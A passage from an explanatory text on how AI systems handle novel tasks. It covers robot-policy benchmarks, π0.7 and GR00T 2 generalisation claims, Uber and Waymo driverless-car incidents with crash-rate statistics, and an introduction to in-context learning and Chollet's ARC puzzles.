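2. The evaluator arranges any scene and writes any instruction.
3. Each policy attempts the task from nearly the same starting position.
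4. The evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

The server combines the preferences into a ranking. In the basic version of the calculation, each policy has an ability θ, and

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

With an ability gap of 1, evaluators are expected to prefer the stronger policy about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended this formula to account for the difficulty of each task, because two policies are hard to tell apart on a task that is easy or impossible for both.

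They collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also had every policy attempt every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The ranking from the comparisons agreed better with the results of these trials than a conventional evaluation did, in which one group runs all the policies on a small, fixed set of tasks. A developer's own set of tasks can therefore rank policies misleadingly even if the developer is honest.

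A ranking does not show how good the best policy is. If two policies nearly always fail, one may still win most comparisons by getting slightly closer to completing the task, so the progress scores are needed too. RoboArena is not fully independent of the companies, since Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine worked on both it and π0.5. It relies on hidden policy identities and many evaluators to protect against bias. It tests a single arm at a table, which leaves out the walking, bending and reaching across a bed that made Figure's tasks difficult.

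Gao and colleagues' real-robot trials also used arms rather than whole robots in homes. A comparable test for household robots would let outsiders choose the homes, the objects and the chores. The chores would be the hardest of these for the robot, because the tests of π0.5 and Helix 2.5 used only tasks that had training data. Physical Intelligence has tried to go beyond such tasks with a later model, π0.7.

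## A robot model given tasks it has no data for

Physical Intelligence announced π0.7 on 16 April 2026, a year after π0.5. The company tested the new model on chores for which it had collected no recordings, and on familiar chores with a robot that had never done them in training. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model whose main novelty is how much information its prompt contains. The prompt is the input that accompanies the live camera images.

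### What the prompt contains

Earlier models in the series took a short description of the task. The prompt for π0.7 can also include:

- the current step, such as "open the fridge door"
- goal images, which are generated pictures of how the scene should soon look from up to three of the robot's cameras
- a speed label, based on how long a recording lasts
- a quality label from 1 to 5
- a mistake label, which marks whether the robot is making an error in that part of the recording
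- the control mode, meaning whether the model outputs joint angles or gripper positions

People add the quality and mistake labels to the training recordings by hand.

A second model, adapted from an image generator, draws the goal images from the robot's current view and the current step. It draws a new set whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. A picture can show how the gripper should hold the handle, which the words "open the fridge door" don't specify. The image generator had also trained on pictures from the web, so it can draw scenes missing from the robot recordings. The policy then has the easier task of finding movements that lead from the current view to the goal image.

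During training, Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the prompt, and only a quarter of the examples included goal images. The finished model can therefore work with whichever parts are available.

### Learning from poor demonstrations

A policy that imitates its demonstrations also imitates their mistakes, so developers often discard the worst recordings. The labels make this unnecessary. If o stands for what the robot observes, a for a movement and m for the labels, a policy trained without labels learns the average

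p(a | o) = Σ p(m | o) · p(a | o, m)

Suppose 40% of the shirt-folding recordings deserve a quality score of 5, and the robot grips the collar well in 95% of those but in only 50% of the rest. A policy that reproduces the mixture grips the collar well

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%

of the time. A policy trained with the labels learns the two rates separately, and a developer can ask for the 95% version by putting "quality: 5" in the prompt. In their tests, Ai and colleagues always asked for the highest quality, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings for that task had reached.

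The poor recordings are still useful because they include situations that good ones rarely do, such as a half-folded shirt that has slipped. Training on these situations can keep small errors from compounding. Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on trials by earlier models, including failures, but left out trials of any task they used to test generalisation.

To check the effect of the labels, they sorted recordings of people steering robots to fold T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. Adding the worse recordings could make the model worse without labels, but with labels it kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell.

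### Short tasks and reversed habits

The robot did several short tasks from an instruction alone, although nobody had collected robot data specifically for them. It pressed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a rice cooker, wiped objects such as a ruler and a pair of headphones, and spun a desk fan. However, its training instructions included wiping a counter, so wiping headphones combined a familiar kind of movement with a new object.

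Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The failure rate therefore often more than doubles, from under 10% to between 20% and 40%. Whether that is acceptable depends, as in a warehouse, on the consequences of each failure.

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 ignored its instructions, as many policies had on LIBERO, by asking it to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In that data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In the test, the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. A policy that repeated the training pattern would get all twelve wrong. In a second test, the robot had to move a plate of food from a microwave to a fridge, when the company had only collected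 data of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave.

Earlier models struggled with both tests, and π0.7 made much more progress. It needed the goal images to succeed at the microwave task. The image generator could draw the plate in the fridge, even though the robot recordings always showed the plate being taken out of it.

### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

A single instruction was not enough for longer tasks. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026).

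A person then coached the robot through the task, naming each step when it was ready: grasp the handle, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. Ai and colleagues tested this method on three kitchen tasks that took up to five minutes: loading the air fryer, tipping fake fries out of it onto a plate, and toasting and serving half a bagel. With the same coaching, π0.5 and π0.6 did very badly because they could not follow the instructions well enough. π0.7 did much better, and better still when it was also given goal images.

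These results measure task progress. The robot did not have to cook anything in the air fryer task, which was worth four points: one each for opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the drawer.

Coaching also produces training data, because each session records what the cameras captured and which step the coach named. Ai and colleagues fine-tuned a version of π0.7 on these records, so nobody had to steer the robot's arms to collect new data. This version names the next step, and the original model carries it out. On five tasks, the robot made about as much progress this way as it had with a live coach.

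The robot could already make most of the movements but could not determine which one came next. So a person still had to provide the procedure for the long tasks, as Lovelace expected, although the robot worked out how to carry out each step. The scores don't show whether a robot coached on one air fryer could use another with a lid instead of a drawer.

### Folding a shirt with a different pair of arms

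Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry-folding data with small, light arms and none with the UR5e, a longer and much heavier industrial arm. The π0.7 model had trained on recordings of the UR5e doing other tasks, so its training data covered both the robot and the task, but not the combination.

The table shows how the models coped as the two robots became less alike or the task more delicate.

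| Task | Robot in the task's training data | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small, two arms | All three models did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack, stacking food containers | UR5e, two arms | Small, two arms | π0.5 did badly, π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Putting shirts in a grocery bag | Small, two arms | UR5e, one arm | π0.7 did much better than the others |
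| Folding towels and shirts | Small, two arms | UR5e, two arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with goal images |

π0.7 adapted its movements to the robot instead of simply replaying the demonstrated ones. People steering the small arms often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it, whereas π0.7 made the UR5e grip from straight above, which suits its longer arms better. For the grocery bag, the small robot needed one arm to hold the bag open while the other put the shirt in, but the taller UR5e could reach in with a single arm. The model may have learned how a UR5e grips things from recordings of that robot doing other tasks.

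For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold a shirt by steering the UR5e. They had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots. Not all of them were new to the UR5e, but none had folded a shirt with it, and they had no practice before their first attempt.

| | Task progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with goal images | 85.6% | 80% |
| Ten expert operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

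The near-tie in success rates is less precise than it looks. Each operator had three attempts, which makes 30 trials, and the 95% margin for a success rate of about 80% is

1.96 · √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 14 percentage points

The margin is probably wider because attempts by the same person are not independent. The published figure also doesn't fit 30 pass-or-fail trials, since 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%. Ai and colleagues do not say how many trials the robot had.

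The people were also at a disadvantage because the arm is awkward to steer, and they would probably have improved with practice. The result is still impressive because the model's first attempts at folding shirts with this robot were roughly as successful as those of people who knew the task well. It could also be useful, since a company could collect demonstrations on cheap, light arms and then use the skill on industrial ones.

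### Does variety help with new tasks?

The tests of π0.5 had not fully separated the effect of the data's variety from that of its quantity. To do this, Ai and colleagues trained two more versions of π0.7, each on 80% of the robot data. One lacked the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks, and the other lacked a random fifth.

On some of the short new tasks, the reduced version without the most varied data did significantly worse than the other reduced version and the full model. Both reduced versions had the same amount of data, so the difference between them came from what the missing recordings contained.

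This may be because practice on many different tasks makes a model better at combining skills in general. Or the most varied recordings may happen to include clips that closely resemble the test tasks, so removing those recordings also removes something close to a direct demonstration. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for what π0.7 can do.

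### What "unseen" means

Physical Intelligence searched at length for the data from which π0.7 had learned about air fryers. It found two recordings of a robot closing one in somebody's home, and footage in DROID, a public dataset recorded with a Franka robot arm. The company says these recordings look quite different from what its own robot did, and concludes that π0.7 combined pieces of what it had learned.

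The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions this. In the DROID video, the Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar in structure to loading a sweet potato. The article compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where test questions or near copies of them appear in the training text.

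Together, the recordings cover opening the air fryer, putting something in and closing it, which are three of the four steps that earned points. The fourth, picking up an object, is one of the most common things robots do in training. This suggests that the test was more about transferring a known task to another robot, object and kitchen than about working out how to use an unfamiliar appliance. Such a transfer is still difficult, and it is notable that so few recordings were enough, but it is a smaller achievement than working out a new appliance would be.

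Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine which tasks are unseen in such a large dataset, because a related skill may appear under a different label or as an incidental part of another task. They accept that the model may mostly be "remixing" what it has learned, but argue that this is the essence of compositional generalisation. They consider the practical result the same either way, since a user can ask for a new task instead of collecting data for it.

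But compositional generalisation requires the parts to have been learned separately, and the DROID video shows two of them in one sequence. The practical argument is also incomplete, because a user who has watched the robot load an air fryer still doesn't know whether it will manage the next appliance. If its success depends on related fragments in the training data, the user would need to know whether those fragments exist, and even the company had to search hard to find them for one appliance. In the earlier notation, the user can't tell whether p(x) is zero for the new task.

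Researchers could test the two explanations by removing the recordings most similar to each test task and retraining the model, then comparing it with a model trained with the same number of random recordings removed. If success barely changed, the model would have to be combining more distant skills. They could also build an appliance that works unlike anything on sale, so no dataset could contain it.

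This objection applies less to the shirt-folding result, because a company can check which robots it used to collect laundry data much more easily than it can search every recording for something resembling an air fryer. The shirt-folding result is therefore stronger evidence that π0.7 can combine things it learned separately, although the task was new only to that robot.

### Learning from one demonstration

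When a robot can't do a task from an instruction alone, a person can demonstrate the task. The result then measures how much help a new task requires, rather than what a machine can do with no data. If a few minutes of demonstration are enough, designers don't have to foresee every task, because users can add the missing ones.

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025), from the Robot Learning Lab at Imperial College London, describes a method that needs about as little teaching as a factory arm but gives more flexible results. It divides each task into two phases:

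1. In the alignment phase, the robot brings its gripper to the right position relative to the object.
2. In the interaction phase, it does the part that requires contact, such as inserting or turning something.

The researchers compared two methods for each phase. Behavioural cloning trains a network to imitate the demonstrations, as most vision-language-action models do. Retrieval finds a suitable stored demonstration and reuses it. Across 3,450 real trials, retrieval consistently did better in both phases when there were fewer than ten demonstrations per task. With that few demonstrations, dividing the task into phases made learning about ten times as data-efficient as training one network to do the whole task.

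The resulting system, MT3, can learn an everyday task from one demonstration and then do it with new objects of the same kind. Its alignment phase resembles the camera correction used with factory arms. The advantage over cloning makes sense because a network cannot learn from one demonstration which features of the scene matter. MT3's designers supplied part of that information by assuming that the movement should follow the object.

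That assumption suits tasks like putting a plug in a socket, where the same movement works once the gripper is in place. It seems less suited to folding a shirt, which changes shape as the robot handles it.

### GR00T 2 with no, one and five demonstrations

The chip company NVIDIA took the opposite approach and pretrained one large model on as much varied data as possible. Segye Ilbo's *엔비디아, 로봇 정밀 손작업 가르치는 AI 공개…시연 5회에 성공률 95%* reports that the company presented the model, GR00T 2, at a robot-learning conference in Austin, Texas, on 9 November 2026.

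GR00T 2 is a world action model like ΔWAM, so it predicts video as well as movements. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* argues that vision-language-action models are good at identifying objects and following instructions, but have trouble with physical movements they weren't trained on. Video contains far more kinds of movement than robot recordings do, so a model that learns to predict video might handle new movements better.

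According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), NVIDIA trained the model on 402,730 hours of video from cameras worn on people's heads as they worked, 10,184 hours recorded with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of people steering robots. The head-camera video made up 92% of the total.

NVIDIA then tested the model on 50 tasks the robot had not practised:

| Demonstrations per task | Average success rate |
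|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

With no demonstrations, the robot completed 40 of the tasks at least once and never completed the other ten. Its average success rate on those 40 tasks was 50%. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record, and the fine-tuning took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card.

However, NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, as Infobae notes, citing TechRepublic. The average after five demonstrations was therefore almost certain to be high. Suppose the company had tried 100 tasks, and the 50 that failed to qualify averaged 40% after five demonstrations. The average over all 100 would be

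0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%

The published results do not include the number of tasks that failed to qualify, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger. The selection probably also raised the other two averages, because tasks that are easy after five demonstrations tend to be easier with none. The results support the narrower conclusion that GR00T 2 can learn to do at least 50 tasks reliably from a few minutes of data each.

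"No demonstrations" also means there were none on the robot being tested. The pretraining data contains more than 400,000 hours of people at work, so it may well include many of the same tasks done by hand. In a separate test, NVIDIA used such video deliberately. According to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), it trained the model on videos of people demonstrating four laboratory procedures, with no robot data for these tasks. A robot with two mechanical hands then succeeded at all four, although nobody had steered it through them.

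Human video seems to help GR00T 2, just as pretraining on it helped Helix 2.5. On 72 tasks for the same robot, success on the real robot rose from 50% with none of the human video in training to 70% with all of it.

The 40% for GR00T 2 can't be ranked against the 60–80% for π0.7, because the two companies chose different tasks and used different robots. Both found that longer tasks go better when a separate model or a person sets the order of the steps. For assembling toys from scattered parts, NVIDIA added a reasoning model that divides the job into steps and monitors progress, much as a human coach did for π0.7. The robots assembled a toy aeroplane, tractor and car in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts with the reasoning model, compared with 71 to 84 without it. But the reasoning model is slow. When sorting rubbish, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions.

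NVIDIA's researchers also acknowledge that GR00T 2 cannot use touch directly and sometimes misses subtle mistakes, such as a half-tightened screw. A humanoid that had to wipe up a spill with a towel under its foot succeeded less than half the time. NVIDIA plans to release the model in December 2026, which will let outsiders choose their own tasks.

Spending three minutes demonstrating a new task is reasonable in a factory or kitchen, where somebody can see the robot failing, stop it and show it what to do. But a driverless taxi that meets something new in moving traffic has to respond before anybody can teach it.

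## Driverless taxis in situations their makers did not plan for

American regulators collect reports on what driverless taxis do wrong, so the public record of rare events is much larger for these cars than for household robots. Most of the recent record concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo has more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and provides about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

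### The operational design domain

Under US federal guidance, the written list that makes up an automated car's operational design domain should cover speeds, types of road, the geographic area, and conditions such as weather. Uber had such a list for its test cars in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set it out in its report on a fatal crash there, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

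- **Roads:** urban and rural routes that Uber had already mapped, but no highways
- **Speed:** up to 45 mph
- **Weather:** anything except heavy rain and snow
- **Surface:** dry or wet, but without accumulated snow
- **Light:** day, night or twilight

The software enforced only part of this list. It would not start unless the car was on a mapped route, but the person in the driver's seat had to judge the weather.

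When one of Uber's cars was about to leave its mapped area, it sounded an alert so that the person at the wheel could take over. If nobody did, it sounded another and gradually slowed down. A taxi with nobody at the wheel must instead bring itself to a reasonably safe state, which regulators call a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. It can also contact remote assistance, a person elsewhere who gives it information or advice while the car still does the driving.

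Stopping is a good response on a quiet street, but a stopped car can be dangerous on a freeway and can block an ambulance anywhere. An operational design domain also describes roads and weather far better than it describes what other people might do on the road.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was on a mapped route at about 44 mph, and the road was dry and had street lights. These conditions were all within the car's operational design domain.

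The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators reconstructed how the software classified her from then on:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight on, in the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
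| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight on, in the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software needed at least two positions to calculate which way she was moving, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. Between changes, it assigned her a typical goal for the new class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. The software could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

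Uber had also limited how sharply the software could brake. The deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s² or build up faster than 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the limit. A car travelling at 20 m/s, or 45 mph, would cover about 26 m in that time and still be moving at 15 m/s. The rest of the stop would take

15² / (2 × 7) = 16 m

The car needed 42 m to stop, a distance it covered in a little over two seconds, so it had to start braking at least that long before the impact to stop before reaching the woman. By then it had been detecting her for over three seconds, but the software still placed her outside the car's path.

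The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but another rule then delayed its response by one second. Uber was worried about violent braking for false alarms, so the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator during that time. After the delay, it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. In that case, it was designed only to sound an alarm and slow down gradually, not to brake as hard as possible to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

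The operator had been looking down towards her phone. NTSB investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. They found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. Bainbridge had already described the risk of leaving a person to watch over a machine that usually works. Yet Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, and it switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

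Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for any pedestrian, and to brake in an emergency without waiting. When Uber simulated the crash with the new version, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. But the engineers already knew about this case when they made the changes, so the simulation provides little evidence about how the software would handle a pedestrian who behaves in some other unusual way.

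### Waymo and school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had planned for school buses, which are common, but in the autumn of 2025 its cars began driving past them after stopping, while children might still be crossing.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A software release in August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car moved on to clear the road. Like MCAS, the older feature worked as designed on a false input. Here the prediction software was new, so testing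 the feature before August could not have exposed the fault.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 illegal passes by 5 December. A district spokesman told CBS News that the 20th citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*).

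In another case, the car did request help. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a person in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus.

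In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Floods and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). A novelty detector of the kind used in factories would not have prevented this, because the software had already detected the danger but lacked a safe response.

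Waymo first narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are allowed to drive. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It could do this within hours, whereas training the software to assess floodwater takes longer and may not work. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after a later software update. During heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November, Waymos stopped in flooded streets, which was safer than driving into a creek but blocked traffic until the company paused the service.

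Freeway construction zones caused more persistent trouble. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the May incidents happened because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software to correct both faults and slow the cars near possible roadworks, and began returning them to freeways on 25 June.

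The problem came back within months. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In one, on 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and filed another recall, this time without a finished remedy.

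The patrol cars were carrying out a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across every lane with their lights on to create a gap in traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him too. He did not know the procedure, but he guessed that the police did not want him to overtake a patrol car swerving with its lights on, so he stayed behind it. A driver who has no rule for such a case can still handle it by working out what the police are trying to do.

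A crash on 8 May 2026 was more like the one in Tempe. Police officers were directing traffic by hand, and one signalled a Waymo to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. The software had apparently lost the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, much as Uber's software lost a pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassified her. Waymo finished updating its cars in early November.

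### How a power cut stopped so many cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that these requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and that cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

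Nearly 1,600 stops lasted two minutes or more, according to GSMinfo's account of later city hearings. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, one Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times. Some of the stops may have happened away from dark signals, so dividing their number by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate.

Smart Cities Dive reports that the safety researcher Philip Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Waymo's cars had a rule for dark traffic lights, but the company had not prepared for so many cars to need help at once.

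The difference is easy to underestimate. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, at unrelated moments. On average ten cars need help at once, and the number exceeds 25 less than once in 50,000 checks. Twenty-five assistants would almost always be enough. Then a power cut makes 200 of the cars ask within the same minute. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits

(200 / 25) × 30 s = 4 minutes

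By then, the first cars to get an answer have reached another dark signal and may be requesting help again. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, also noted that some stationary Waymos were blocking others. Staff may therefore have to free them in a particular order, which is hard if remote assistance treats every car as a separate case.

Shared software can cause simultaneous failures even without a queue. A badly marked lane closure confuses only some human drivers, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake there, which may be why seven Waymos entered construction lanes on a single day. The school-bus fault similarly spread through one software release. On 4 July 2026, holiday gridlock in San Francisco lasted so long that several Waymos ran out of charge and blocked the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic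 Jam* (Trock, 2026).

A company can also correct a whole fleet much faster than anyone could retrain thousands of drivers. After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions with less hesitation, and said it would revise its emergency plans. California has since given emergency officials the power to order a company's cars out of an area within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*), though the order will only help if the cars can still move.

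### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's overall safety figures are much better than these incidents might suggest. In December 2025 the company claimed 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. By then its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the rate per million miles was falling.

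Researchers compare a fleet's crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers. If people had 4 injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 400 in 100 million miles, while a fleet with 80% fewer would have about 80. Chance cannot explain so large a difference. But 100 million miles without a death would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have roughly a 30% chance of covering that distance without one.

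The human crash rate is harder to get right. Waymo says it uses statistically comparable benchmarks, but it calculates the comparison itself and has an interest in the result. Its cars also stop operating in floods, while many people drive on, so the company avoids some of the most dangerous miles. But people often don't report minor crashes to the police, so the comparison could also make Waymo look worse than it is.

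Even if the 80% is accurate, it is compatible with very poor performance in rare events. Suppose the taxis average 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 200 in unusual ones, and one mile in a thousand is unusual. Their overall rate is

0.999 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 200 = 0.8 per million miles

That is 80% below the assumed human rate of 4. But if people average 20 crashes per million miles in unusual conditions, the taxis crash ten times as often as people do in those conditions. With these invented numbers, the taxis would lose their overall advantage once nearly 2% of all miles were in unusual conditions.

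Crash rates also leave out most of the failures described above. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, and blocking an ambulance does not count as a crash. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, says a stalled Waymo takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo. City employees spend some of their time dealing with these stalls.

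The cars handle some sudden events well. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. Federal investigators are still examining the case. If Waymo is right, the car did better than a person would have because it only had to brake at once, whereas at a traffic break it would have had to understand what other people were doing.

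### Entering a new city

Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it opens in a new city, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). This description doesn't include how many local miles the company drives first. California requires at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026), but Waymo may drive much further than that.

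Permission to expand can also take a long time. The DMV approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo in Northern California on 21 November 2025. The state's utilities commission, which regulates passenger services, did not approve the matching safety plan until August 2026, according to its letter (CPUC, 2026).

The legal minimum can expose common local problems, such as an unusual junction on a busy route, but it is far too short to measure safety. At 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, 100,000 miles would produce an average of 0.08 crashes, so even a fleet several times as dangerous would probably have none. Rare events are just as hard to find. If a situation arises once in a million miles, the chance of meeting it during the tests is

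1 − e^(−0.1) = 9.5%

Waymo has to rely on its experience in other cities to cover most of what the local tests miss. Much of that experience comes from California, where its cars drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 onwards, according to a California State Assembly paper. This may prepare the cars well for ordinary traffic in Texas, but Waymo may not find out how they handle a flooded Texas road until they are already in service.

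## Language models on puzzles built to be new

Outsiders know little about what a commercial language model trained on. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Further training improves how it follows instructions and solves problems. The finished model can translate a letter, write a program or explain a joke, although nobody wrote rules for these tasks. But its training text contained many translations, programs and jokes, so these abilities don't show how it would handle a task unlike anything in that text.

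### Learning a rule from the prompt

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that their model GPT-3 could pick up some tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Suppose a prompt uses an invented word:

plonk 3 → 10

plonk 5 → 16

plonk 8 → 25

plonk 11 → ?

The first line fits at least three rules: multiply by 3 and add 1, add 7, or square the number and add 1. For the last line, these rules would give 34, 18 and 122. The second line rules out adding 7, which would give 12, and squaring and adding 1, which would give 26. The third line fits the remaining rule, so the answer is 34.

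A model that answers 34 has not changed. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, are the same before and after, whereas fine-tuning would have altered them. If a user asks for "plonk 11" in a new conversation without the examples, the model has nothing to go on. One common way to describe the process is

p(answer | examples) = Σ p(rule | examples) · p(answer | rule)

where the sum runs over possible rules, and each example lowers the probability of the rules that don't fit it. ANYmal's walking policy did something similar when it used its recent movements to adjust to the ground.

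The formula also suggests a limit on what examples can teach a model. Training determines how probable each rule is before the model sees any examples, and examples cannot raise a probability of zero. "Plonk" is ordinary arithmetic under a new name, so the model can answer correctly while staying close to its training data.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it. They can program their own knowledge into a system or give it more practice, and either will raise its score. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula is long, but for a task the system learns to a required standard, the central part is roughly

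efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. If one system masters a game in 50 moves and another needs 50,000 practice games, they end up with the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Giving Marcus's copying network the odd numbers raises its score, but it also raises the experience in the denominator.

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to limit how much a solver could rely on prior knowledge and experience. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on knowledge that almost everybody has, such as counting and the idea that objects persist. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles secret.

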